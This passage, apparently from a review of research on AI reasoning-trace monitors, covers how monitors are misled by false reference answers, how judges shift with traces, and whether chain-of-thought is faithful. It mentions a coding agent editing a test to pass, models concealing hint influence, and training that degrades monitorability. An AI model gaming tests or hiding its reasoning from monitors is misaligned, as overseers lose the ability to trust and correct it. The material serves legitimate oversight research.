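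On the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step, showing monitors the trusted answer changed their recall by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030). There is no evidence that the trusted answer helped them find these errors, and it may have made them more likely to accept the solutions. With only 24 cases, a small benefit is still possible. Yeadon and colleagues also measured how well monitors separated faulty from sound solutions when the final answer was correct. Balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the trusted answer and 0.597 with it.

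The same pattern appeared when monitors revised their verdicts after seeing the trusted answer. Of the solutions they had first accepted, they flagged 93.8% of those with wrong answers, but only 18.0% of those with correct answers and a false step. To account for the effect of being asked twice, the researchers also had monitors reconsider without seeing the answer. Compared with that control, seeing the answer increased the share of flags withdrawn by 41.4 percentage points on sound solutions, where the flags were mistaken, and by 18.9 points on correct-answer solutions with a false step, where the flags were correct.

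A rule that never reads the solution does better than the average monitor with the trusted answer. The rule compares the solution's final answer with the reference answer and flags the solution if they differ. It flags all 83 solutions with wrong answers, none of the 24 with a correct answer and a false step, and none of the 130 sound ones:

- Share of faulty solutions flagged: 83 / 107 = 0.776
- Share of sound solutions left unflagged: 130 / 130 = 1
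- Balanced accuracy: (0.776 + 1) / 2 = 0.888

The rule also beats Fable 5 working without the answer, but it needs the reference answer, which users usually don't have. A score of 0.796 with the trusted answer is therefore a poor guide to how a monitor would do in deployment, and the scores without that answer are the relevant ones. Li and colleagues had the same problem in their test with the false expert endorsement, where a rule based on the final answer matched GPT-5.4.

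The trusted answer helped monitors less with locating the error, a stricter test than flagging the solution. With the answer, missed errors fell from 38.3% of faulty solutions to 16.5%, but flags placed after the true first error rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that monitors may have worked backwards from the wrong conclusion, though they didn't test this. Some of the low location scores are also due to uncertain labels. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the models and the final label all agreed on the first wrong step, monitors located it 38.2% of the time without the answer and 63.2% with it.

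### Swapping the trusted answer

Solutions with right and wrong answers differ in other ways too, so Yeadon and colleagues also tested seven monitors in an experiment that kept the solution the same and changed only the supposedly trusted answer.

Monitors judged 82 solutions with wrong answers after being told that each wrong answer was known to be correct. The share they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true reference answer and 38.9 points lower than with no reference answer, so the false answer did more than remove the benefit of a true one. It also misled better monitors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's flag rate fell from 84.1% with no reference answer to 26.8% with the false one, and Fable 5's fell from 83.3% to 19.2%.

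When shown the false answer, monitors often accepted even solutions whose errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a monitor without a reference answer had identified the exact first false step. It accepted 98 of these solutions (55.4%) when shown the false answer, compared with only 2 when shown the true answer.

For 50 sound solutions, the researchers did the reverse and presented another model's wrong answer as the known correct one. The flag rate rose by 0.580. Of the 199 new flags, 165 were for a step in the middle of the solution rather than its conclusion, although those steps were labeled correct. A monitor's explanation of where a solution went wrong can therefore be made up to fit the answer it was told is correct.

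This behavior isn't necessarily irrational. The prompt presented the reference answer as correct, and if that were true, a matching conclusion would be good evidence for the solution. But the behavior is a problem for anyone who treats the monitor's flags as evidence about the reasoning. Reference answers are also sometimes wrong by accident, as with the 16 defective benchmark answers. If a model has learned one of those answers from leaked test data, its solution will match the reference, which gives the monitor a reason to accept it.

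### Judging each step before the answer exists

The step-by-step condition is the closest this study comes to live monitoring. At each step, the monitor received the problem and the solution so far, and judged whether that step introduced the first error. A single positive verdict flagged the solution, and the first step with a positive verdict counted as the error's location.

The monitors did a little worse than with the whole solution. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614, and the share of errors they located exactly fell from 0.261 to 0.196. They missed 42.2% of the faulty solutions, up from 38.3%. When a monitor locates the error exactly, it raises the alarm as soon as the model has written the false step, which is about as early as it can without predicting the error. On average, this happened for only about one faulty solution in five.

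The missing answer isn't the only possible cause of the drop. The monitor also didn't have the later steps, which might have made an earlier mistake obvious. It made a separate decision at each step, so false alarms could accumulate over the solution. It also made many more calls than a monitor that reads the solution once, so the two conditions didn't use the same amount of compute.

However, false alarms didn't accumulate for every monitor. Fable 5 flagged 3.3% of sound solutions when it read one step at a time and 3.9% when it read the whole solution. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of sound solutions when it read step by step, too many for it to be used to decide when to interrupt a model. Weak monitors, more than live monitoring itself, may explain why the average monitor raises too many alarms in live use.

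The result is also limited as a test of early warning because the last check in each solution included the final answer. Yeadon and colleagues don't report how many first alarms came only at that check, so the balanced accuracy of 0.614 may include alarms first raised when the monitor saw the answer. A stricter test would stop the monitor before the last step and count how many wrong answers it had flagged by then.

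### How much the question gives away

Every monitor in the physics study saw all or part of the solution, so the study can't show how much seeing the steps helps a monitor compared with seeing only the final answer. Measuring that requires comparing monitors that see only the question or the answer with monitors that also see a summary or a trace.

Algaba, Carlon and colleagues (2026) built such a series of conditions, which they call an observability ladder, in *How much does a reasoning summary reveal?* Their readers predicted whether a model's answer was correct. According to Yeadon and colleagues, the extra value of summaries and traces varied substantially depending on whether the reader could see the question and how strong the reader was.

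A strong reader who sees the question can work out an answer and compare it with the model's, so the trace adds less. A reader who doesn't see the question can learn from the trace what the question was and how hard it looked, so the trace may seem very informative even if the reader's prediction doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues make a related point about difficulty, which is why they compared conditions on the same solution instead of asking which questions a model would get wrong.

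In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) cut off the traces of seven reasoning models at various points and had other models pick the answer from what had been written so far. Their main reader was Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI that chooses among fixed options in one pass without writing any text. As a control, Jev also answered without a trace, to measure how well it could do from the question alone.

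| Benchmark | Jev, question only | Reasoning models, full run |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 78.3% | 88.3% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 56.2% | 66.3% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| MedXpertQA (expert medicine) | 32.2% | 48.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| Average | 68.0% | 76.9% |

Jev scored 68.0% from the question alone, while the reasoning models scored 65.5% when the researchers cut them off after 500 tokens and made them answer. On MMLU-Pro, full reasoning gained less than two percentage points over Jev without a trace. So a reader of partial traces could get 84% of MMLU-Pro questions right with almost no help from the traces.

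The readers also differed in how much they gained from a trace. On a common set of cases, Jev was right 66.7% of the time with the question alone, and GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model that the researchers also used as a decision model, was right 56.0% of the time. Seeing the end of a finished trace corrected 14.4% of Jev's answers and turned 5.2% from right to wrong, a net gain of 9.2 percentage points. For Luna, it corrected 24.7% and turned 4.9% from right to wrong, a net gain of 19.8 points. Much of the difference between these gains comes from the models' accuracy without a trace rather than how well they can use one. In the cases where every reader was wrong without a trace, both were right about 34% of the time with one.

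Early parts of a trace helped much less. After the first tenth of the trace, 6.2% of Jev's answers had changed from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong. The benefit depended on the task. At that point, Jev had gained 8.6 points on MedXpertQA but lost 0.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, where it gained 10.9 points by the end of the trace.

These results measure accuracy at answering questions, not at predicting errors. Jev could be used as a monitor that raises an alarm whenever its answer differs from the reasoning model's. But when Jev read roughly the last 1,000 tokens of a completed trace, it chose the same option as the reasoning model 99.1% of the time. The reasoning models were wrong in about 23% of runs, so even if every disagreement fell on a wrong answer, this monitor would catch only about 4% of the errors (0.9 / 23). A reader that answers well from a finished trace may do so by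 adopting the trace's conclusion. A reader shown only the question is less accurate but more independent, so its disagreements might catch more errors, but it would also raise many more false alarms.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) studied the same matter in the reasoning model itself in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* They stopped Qwen3-14B at set points on 500 MMLU-Pro questions and recorded its preferred option. The model was right 50.4% of the time with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192, almost the same as the 76.8% for finished traces. They kept the answers from traces that finished before the limit, so these figures avoid the selection problem that David found, where only hard questions remain at late positions.

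When Carlon and colleagues replaced the reasoning with equally long reasoning about another question, accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points, which shows that the content mattered. Random tokens lowered accuracy less, presumably because they don't lead the model toward a wrong answer. The researchers also found that the model often assigned a high probability to wrong early answers, so a monitor couldn't rely on early confidence to tell which partial traces were going well.

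*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well correctness can be predicted as a reader sees more of the trace. The reader is a version of Qwen2.5-7B with a trained signal for whether it can answer a question. On 440 MATH problems, the signal separated right from wrong solutions better as the model saw more of the reasoning, and reached an AUROC of 0.91 with the full trace. As with most of the probes, the solutions compared were to different problems, so difficulty may account for part of the separation.

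The same study found that the signal responds to things other than correctness. Among 1,149 trivia questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts, the signal was somewhat higher when the attempts gave the same wrong answer. Adding related but incorrect sentences before the question also raised the signal, though accuracy fell slightly. A trace full of relevant but false statements might have a similar effect on a monitor.

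### Traces that make a judge stricter

A trace can change how often a judge rejects answers without making it better at telling good answers from bad ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with 19 tasks about choosing a restaurant. In one, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. An assistant recommends either a restaurant that meets all three requirements or one that is too expensive. The judge sees the candidates, the recommendation and customer reviews, at least one of which always reveals the problem with the bad choice.

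The study varied the trace and whether each review was labeled with the restaurant it described. The recommendation came with no trace, a four-step summary, a detailed walkthrough of each requirement, or the same walkthrough with an added claim to have rechecked the requirement that the bad choice violates. The researchers generated all the traces from templates. Five language models gave 4,551 usable judgments.

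The judges caught nearly every bad recommendation whatever the trace, but the trace affected how often they rejected good ones. In the version where reviews didn't say which restaurant they were about, the judges wrongly rejected 39% of good recommendations when shown no trace and 60% when shown a detailed one. Qwen3-Next-80B's rate rose from 58% with no trace to 96% with the most elaborate one. The rate rose much less for two Claude Opus models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

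Chen and colleagues describe this with two quantities from signal detection theory, a set of methods for studying decisions under uncertainty. Let H be the share of bad recommendations that the judge rejects, F the share of good ones that it rejects, and z the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

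Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the judge separates good from bad. The criterion (c) measures how much evidence it needs before it rejects, and a lower value means it rejects more readily. Without a trace, H was 98.6% and F was 39%, so z(H) is 2.20 and z(F) is −0.28, which gives d′ = 2.48 and c = −0.96. The researchers report 2.42 and −0.94 because they apply a small correction for shares near 0% or 100%. With a detailed trace, d′ was 2.66 and c was −1.59, so the judges' sensitivity hadn't fallen, but they had become much stricter.

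The finding on strictness is solid, but the finding that sensitivity held steady depends on about four judgments. The judges missed about 4 of 285 bad recommendations when they saw no trace and none when they saw a detailed one. If they had missed 1.4% in both conditions, d′ would have fallen to about 1.94. Because the judges caught nearly all the bad recommendations without a trace, the experiment also left almost no room for a trace to help them find more.

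The judge was strict partly because the reviews didn't name the restaurant. About 60% of the stated reasons for rejecting good recommendations were that the judge couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names removed this complaint and lowered the rate of wrongful rejections. But the rate still rose with more elaborate traces in the three models that weren't from Anthropic, from 25% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B. In many of these rejections, the judge treated a requirement as violated because no review confirmed it.

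An operator couldn't use the judge's confidence to filter out these mistakes, at least with Qwen3-Next-80B, the worst-affected model. Its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

Whether a stricter judge is worse depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For 500 good and 500 bad recommendations, Chen and colleagues calculate that a detailed trace prevents 7 misses and adds 105 false alarms. The trace therefore helps overall only if a miss is more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

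These traces only claim that something was checked ("satisfies 'budget'") and show no working to inspect. A trace that includes a calculation, such as 12 times 15, gives the judge a step it can verify, and may affect it differently. The experiment is still a good reason to compare monitors with and without the trace at the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise, a trace that merely makes a monitor flag more answers, whether right or wrong, could raise its recall and seem to help it detect errors.

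### People who read traces

People may use traces differently than language models do. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people each solved ten reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. One group saw only a language model's answer, another saw the full trace before the answer, and another saw a summary of the trace next to the answer.

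People who saw summaries performed at the same level as those who saw only the answer, so the summaries gave no measurable help. This matters because summaries are all that most users of closed models can get. The full trace and the summary also appeared at different times, so any difference between those two groups could come from timing as well as content. The test measured how well people solved problems, which depends both on whether they spot a wrong answer from the model and on whether they can find the right one themselves.

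### Why results on misconduct don't carry over

The best-known evidence that traces help monitors comes from a different problem, which is detecting misconduct. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Their test suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, and OpenAI divides them into three types:

- *Intervention* tests change something in the model's situation and ask whether a monitor can detect the effect on its behavior.
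- *Process* tests ask how the model arrived at its result.
- *Outcome-property* tests ask whether the result has a particular property.

Guan and colleagues propose a metric of monitorability that developers can track from one model to the next. In their comparison, monitors that read the trace did much better than those that saw only actions and outputs. They warn that this advantage may be fragile and could change with training methods, data or scale.

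A monitor of misconduct often looks for something the model has written down. Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug, so it edits the test to make it pass. The edit alone might look like ordinary maintenance, but the trace may contain the plan in plain words. A monitor that reads the trace then only has to recognize the plan.

When a model writes 12 × 15 = 170 by mistake, usually nothing in the trace points to the error, so the monitor has to do the multiplication itself. Its success depends on whether it has enough knowledge to check the step, which is why Fable 5 and Qwen3-32B could get such different results from the same physics solutions. Without the trace, a monitor can often check an answer by solving the problem again, but it may have no way to learn why an agent took its actions.

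Li and colleagues object more generally to treating monitorability as a single property of a model. They define a behavior as monitorable only for a given class of monitors, and only if those monitors detect it better than a baseline does on new cases. Evidence that monitors can tell whether a hint influenced an answer needn't show that they can tell whether a proof is sound. By that standard, OpenAI's comparison supports reading traces to detect the kinds of behavior it tested. A claim about detecting logical errors would need a separate comparison with monitors that see only the question and the answer.

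Results on physics mistakes also can't safely be assumed to apply to misconduct. Yeadon and colleagues chose these mistakes partly as a stand-in for misconduct, because a correct answer with a false step resembles a task that an agent completed by cheating, in that the result looks fine and only the process is at fault. But in 22 of the 24 such solutions, the false step didn't undermine the argument for the answer, and no model was trying to hide anything from the monitor.

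## Whether the trace reflects the computation behind the answer

As in the Euclid example, a trace can be valid even though the model's answer came from somewhere else, such as the prompt. Reading the trace more closely can't show whether that happened, so researchers have to change something, such as the question, the length of the trace or one of its steps, and see whether the answer changes.

### Four kinds of intervention

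Suppose a model solves the earlier ten-step word problem correctly and writes 12 × 15 = 180 in step 4. Researchers have four main ways to find out what its answer depends on:

- *Planting a hint.* They add a cue to the question, such as a note that an expert favors a certain answer, and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the model switches to the suggested answer and its trace never mentions the note, the trace has left out a cause. The test covers only the planted cause and doesn't show whether the written steps had an influence too.
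- *Cutting the trace short.* They stop the model after step 6, for example, and make it answer at once. If it gives the answer it would have given after step 10, it didn't need steps 7 to 10 to produce that answer. But the answer may not have been final, because one of those steps could still have changed it.
- *Corrupting a step.* They change 180 to 170 in step 4 and have the model answer from the altered text. If the answer changes to match, the model used the step. If it doesn't, the model may have ignored the step, corrected it or found the same information elsewhere in the text.
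- *Resampling from a step.* They let the model continue many times from just before step 4 and many times from just after it, then compare how often the continuations reach a given answer.

Resampling gives each step a number:

effect of a step = share reaching the answer from after the step − share reaching it from before the step

If 60% of continuations from before step 4 reach the right answer and 90% of those from after it do, the step raised the chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points. The method uses only text that the model wrote, but it needs many runs. It also gives a score of zero to a step the model would have written anyway, even if the solution depends on that step.

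### Hints that the trace doesn't mention

Two studies from 2023 established these methods. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues used prompts that pushed models toward particular answers, for example through the worked examples. The models often gave those answers and wrote explanations that didn't mention the influence. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short and corrupted their steps. This could lower accuracy, so at least some of the text affected the answers, but they also found signs that traces may be unfaithful, especially in larger models.

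Both studies predate current reasoning models, but Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that reasoning models also use hints without mentioning them. Reinforcement learning, the training that produces these models, made their traces more faithful at first but didn't make them fully faithful.

A trace can also mention a hint and still have no effect on the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, showed this by combining a hint with resampling. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, 100 anecdotes from a collection of moral dilemmas. Readers strongly agreed that the narrator of each anecdote was in the wrong, but the hint suggested the opposite. The model agreed with the hint's verdict 37% of the time without the hint and 95% with it.

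At least one step changed the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points in 58% of the traces without the hint, but in only 15% of those with it. In most of the hinted traces, then, the outcome was nearly certain before the first step, and even a sentence that acknowledged the hint made little difference. A monitor looking for the step where the verdict went wrong would usually not find one in these traces.

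### Answers that settle while the text deliberates

A model may also favor its eventual answer from the start when nobody has planted a hint. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU, mostly requires recall, while the science questions in GPQA-Diamond usually need several steps. The researchers predicted the final answer from partial traces in three ways:

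- A probe used the activations from all the tokens so far, with learned weights that determined how much each token counted.
- Forced answering cut the trace and made the model choose an option.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, named the answer that the partial trace had indicated, or replied "N/A" if there wasn't one yet.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final answer from the beginning, while the text monitor did so only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the researchers work, reports in its summary *Reasoning Theater* that the probe, which pooled across tokens, averaged 88% accuracy over all positions on MMLU, compared with at most 32% for probes that used a single token.

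One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B more than 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Another question was about the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe favored an answer that would be right in Python 2 until the model noted the difference between the versions at step 38, and then the text and the probe changed together.

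Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of text "performative". They measured it by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the two slopes differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the two benchmarks was much weaker.

This measure is high whenever the model could have answered without reasoning, as with an easy question. The monitor has no evidence at first, so its accuracy must rise from a low level, while a probe that starts near its maximum can't improve much. Model size had a similar effect. In smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probes' early predictions on MMLU were less accurate, and for the smallest model they started near chance. A question that one model can answer from recall may therefore require another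 to reason.

The study also bears on monitors that count words such as "wait". In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe assigned the final answer at least 90% probability throughout. These traces had 0.020 reconsiderations, realizations and backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Boppana and colleagues' abstract says such turning points occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large internal shifts, but by these figures they are only about twice as common when the probe is less certain. The turning points also did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction. A count over a whole trace may therefore reveal some uncertainty, but a single "wait" does not reliably indicate when the favored answer changed.

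### How models arrive at wrong answers

How early models settle on wrong answers matters most for predicting errors. Du and colleagues measured this by resampling 50 times from every step of solutions to mathematics problems. They looked for traces in which more than half of the continuations from every step, including the first, reached the eventual wrong answer. Only 1% to 3% of wrong solutions fitted this description when the models had their reasoning mode off, compared with 12.4% for Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning on.

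With reasoning on, the chance of the eventual wrong answer rose gradually in 59% of wrong traces and mainly in a single step in 24%. With reasoning off, sudden rises were somewhat more common than gradual ones. A gradual rise makes early warning easier because the risk grows while the outcome is still open. However, these were small models working on problems with many possible wrong answers, and a model choosing among four options might settle on a wrong one sooner.

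Du and colleagues also found that turning reasoning on raised, from 24% to 61%, the share of solutions that had a better-than-even chance of being right at every step. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more problems before it began to respond. But the continuations used to estimate that chance include all the reasoning still to come. Someone good at long division has a high chance of success before working out the quotient. A high success rate at the start therefore shows only that the model reliably reaches the answer. Forcing it to answer immediately tests whether it already has the answer.

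### How much text follows the answer

In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) give an often-cited estimate of unnecessary reasoning. They asked five reasoning models for a trial answer after each step on five mathematics and science benchmarks. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the first step where the trial answer matched the final one.

Min and colleagues' measure gives an upper limit on the amount of text that follows commitment, the point after which the answer no longer changes. Suppose the trial answers after successive steps are 12, 21, 21, 12, 21 and then 21 until the end. The measure counts everything after step 2, where 21 first appears, but the model doesn't commit to 21 until step 5. On multiple-choice questions, a guess can also match the final answer by luck.

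Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, applied the logit lens to nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks. The logit lens turns a layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the model's last. At each step they recorded whether the correct answer had more than 30% probability, and whether it had appeared in the text yet. The two signals agreed at 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they recorded, the probability barely changed during the step. They interpret these steps as text written after the answer has settled.

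They tested this interpretation with two interventions. When they cut traces at such steps, accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut at random steps. This is weak evidence that the text was unnecessary, because the method tends to select steps where the model already favors the correct answer and would do well if forced to answer. The other intervention is more convincing. When they replaced the text of these steps, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered it more.

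Still, the study provides little evidence about how early a model settles on a wrong answer. It tracks the probability of the correct answer, so a model that had settled on a wrong one would look uncommitted. The 58.0% is also a share of detector alarms, not steps, and one step could set off several detectors.

These findings don't mean that the content of a trace is irrelevant. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut the traces of five models at every tenth of their length and forced an answer. Accuracy rose overall as the models received more of the trace, with the steepest gains after the 60% mark. They then replaced the trace with other text of the same length:

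| Text given before the forced answer | Change in accuracy compared with no trace |
|---|---|
| The model's full trace | +18.1 to +33.1 percentage points |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

The gain depended mostly on relevant text in the right order, which agrees with the similar control that Carlon and colleagues ran on Qwen3-14B. But on GPQA-Diamond, the models answered 7% to 11% of questions correctly with no trace and incorrectly with the full trace, though some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses among four options. As the trace went on, the models' confidence rose at about the same rate in wrong answers as in right ones, so rising confidence is a sign that a model is settling on an answer but only weak evidence that the answer is right.

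### Lead time before commitment

If a model settles on its answer early, a monitor can raise an alarm well before the model writes the answer but after it has settled on it. Suppose a trace has 10,000 tokens, the model commits to a wrong answer at token 5,000, and the monitor raises an alarm at token 7,000. The alarm comes 3,000 tokens before the written answer but 2,000 tokens after the commitment.

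An operator can still stop the run before the user sees the answer, but asking the model to continue won't help because, by definition, its answer no longer changes. The operator has to restart the run from an earlier point or from the beginning, and the alarm doesn't show how far back to go. Studies that measure lead time only to the written answer can't distinguish this case from one where the model could still have corrected itself.

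If a model has settled on its answer by halfway through the trace, an operator could force a trial answer at that point and check it, for example by substituting a claimed solution into the original equations. This check would come thousands of tokens before the final answer, and nobody would have to read the trace. Where answers are easy to check, this removes part of the trace's advantage over the final answer.

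A trial answer may come before the model has settled on a final one. Min and colleagues tested two common rules for deciding when a model has settled, and recorded the trial answer the first time each rule was met. Under the first rule, confidence above 95%, the trial answer was wrong in 44% of cases on average. Under the second, three identical trial answers in a row, it was wrong in 64%. If the model had continued, it would have reached the right answer in 42% of the wrong cases under the confidence rule and 55% under the repetition rule.

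Even a perfect check of the trial answer would therefore have raised many false alarms about the final one. Min and colleagues' method also checks that recent steps add nothing new before it stops a model. The method cut token use by an average of 26.2% at similar accuracy, but it is meant to save tokens and does not correct a wrong answer that the model has already settled on.

### Finished traces and their last line

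Tests that corrupt a step can be misleading about which steps matter. Many show the model a finished solution containing a false step and ask for the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that the result depends heavily on whether the solution ends with a line such as "The answer is 24".

Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B worked solutions to GSM8K problems and corrupted a third of each solution by changing its numbers and operations. Corrupting the first or middle third had almost no effect on accuracy, while corrupting the last third lowered it from 97% to 21%. When Garcia removed only the line that stated the answer, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by just 4 percentage points, so most of the original drop came from altering the stated answer rather than the steps before it.

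Garcia then kept the reasoning correct and changed only the answer in the last line:

| Model | Accuracy, correct last line | Accuracy, wrong last line | Gave the wrong answer stated in the last line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% |
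| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The smaller models mostly repeated the last line. Qwen 2.5-3B was right 95% of the time when the reasoning was corrupted but the last line was correct. It also followed a wrong last line in 69% of cases when it had written the solution itself. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end, but only 2% of the time when it came in a header before the question.

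The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of size, because the first three models were given a more forceful version of the wrong line than the last two. But the 59% for Qwen 2.5-7B was measured with the plainer version and is still far above the 1% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The largest models may hardly have this weakness, though Garcia tested only one model above 14 billion parameters.

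When the same small models write a solution themselves, they seem to build the answer gradually. Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own solutions and asked for the answer. The model was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the full solution. Fewer than 5% of the answers that ended up right were already right after the first step. This is compatible with Min and colleagues' figure of 41% to 52%, because Garcia counted right answers after a single step, while Min and colleagues counted tokens after the first match anywhere in a much longer trace.

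If researchers corrupt a middle step of a solution but leave the last line intact, the model will often still give the same answer. This shows only that the model didn't need the step once the answer was stated, not that the step had no function. Garcia recommends that researchers also test the model on the question alone, report where the solution states its answer, and corrupt each part of the solution in turn.

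Monitors could have the same weakness, and Jev's almost complete agreement with finished traces may be an example. An operator could remove the final answer before the monitor reads the trace, so that the monitor at least has to rely on the steps.

### Steps that look alike

If only some steps influence the answer, a monitor would benefit from identifying them. Du and colleagues give an example of how hard this is. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error may be in the coordinates of point A. Both sentences look like routine self-checks. Resampling showed that the first had no effect, while the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

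About 2% of steps had a large effect in solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning off. Du and colleagues asked language models to identify these steps from the text and scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model ranks the influential steps above the rest. Random guessing scores about 0.02, and noise in the resampling limits even a perfect model to about 0.6. The best model not trained for the task scored several times below that limit. Models they trained for it scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on those with right answers.

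The influential steps are easier to find in failed solutions, which could help error prediction, but this advantage may come from an easy cue. In wrong solutions, the step that changed the odds was often the one that stated the answer, and an alarm at that step leaves almost no lead time. Live monitoring also happens before anyone knows whether the solution is wrong. When Du and colleagues measured effects on the chance of a correct answer, the effect relevant to error monitoring, the scores were even lower.

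The judges had at most 32 billion parameters, so a stronger judge might do better. But the task is also hard because a step's effect depends on what the model would have written without it, and the step's text doesn't contain that information. A checker can still find that a step is false, though it can't tell from the text how much the answer depends on that step. This fits the earlier finding that most false steps don't affect the answer.

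### Whether prediction needs faithfulness

One response is that an error monitor doesn't need a faithful trace. A feature of the text could predict a wrong answer without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. Sourav and Balwani relied on this idea in their satisfiability study when they looked for warnings in the order of sentence types. OpenAI's researchers apply it differently, by measuring directly whether a monitor detects a behavior. According to Li, Ma and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues argue explicitly that, for live monitoring, it matters whether a monitor can detect the behavior, not whether the trace is faithful.

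Trace length predicts errors without causing them. Ballon and colleagues found that longer traces more often ended in wrong answers, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports the same for Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b on mathematics. But when Ballon and colleagues cut traces short, accuracy fell. The correlation probably arises because models write more when a question is hard for them. A monitor can use it to predict errors, but shortening every trace would cause more of them.

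The case is even stronger in mathematics, where a derivation of a wrong answer to a well-posed question must have a flaw, even if the model chose the answer first and wrote the derivation afterward. A capable checker can find the flaw without knowing what produced the answer. This method fails only when the trace contains no attempt at a derivation, as in many of the failed counting traces, or when the derivation is sound but the reply doesn't match it.

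Evidence of faithfulness doesn't guarantee a useful monitor either. While DeepSeek-14B analyzed code, Li, Ma and colleagues suppressed the component of its activations that their probe had associated with identifying a vulnerability. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random components, which is modest evidence that the written step and the verdict share an internal cause. But the jury of language models judged these analyses poorly. In the test with the false expert endorsement, the monitor identified every changed answer, though seven analyses of the model's activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes. Li, Ma and colleagues note that this failure doesn't prove the traces unfaithful.

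Traces may also be more faithful where errors are most common, because a model that can't solve a problem without writing out steps has to use the text. On GPQA-Diamond, the text and the probe did advance together. But Li, Yang and colleagues found that, across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, writing out steps tended to help accuracy more where the text and the internal signal agreed less, with a correlation of −0.42. One planning benchmark accounts for much of this, and the rank correlation wasn't significant. Boppana and colleagues' result is the better guide to error prediction, since they tracked the answer the model went on to give and not only the correct one.

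### Where faithfulness matters

A correlation between a feature of the trace and errors may not hold on a new task. In algebra, a model might write "wait" when it is failing to solve the problem, but in law questions it might write "wait" because it has learned to consider both sides. A monitor trained on the algebra traces would then raise false alarms in law. This kind of failure occurred with the operator counts, which predicted errors on easy problems but not on hard ones. There is more reason to expect a monitor's warnings to carry over if it detects a step that the answer depends on. Training a model against a monitor can also make the model's traces less informative.

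Repairs also need a causal connection, because correcting a step changes the answer only if the answer depends on that step. If the model settled on its answer at step 2 and wrote the later steps to justify it, it may accept a correction to step 4 and still give the same answer. This may be one reason some of the repairs in earlier sections had so little effect, although in most of those studies the monitor hadn't located the error.

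Ballon and colleagues tested how well a different model can recover from a bad start. They took partial traces that led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to a model that was usually stronger. On GPQA-Diamond:

| Share of the trace provided | Right when forced to answer at once | Right when allowed to continue reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.8% to 34.1% | 42.9% to 68.1% |
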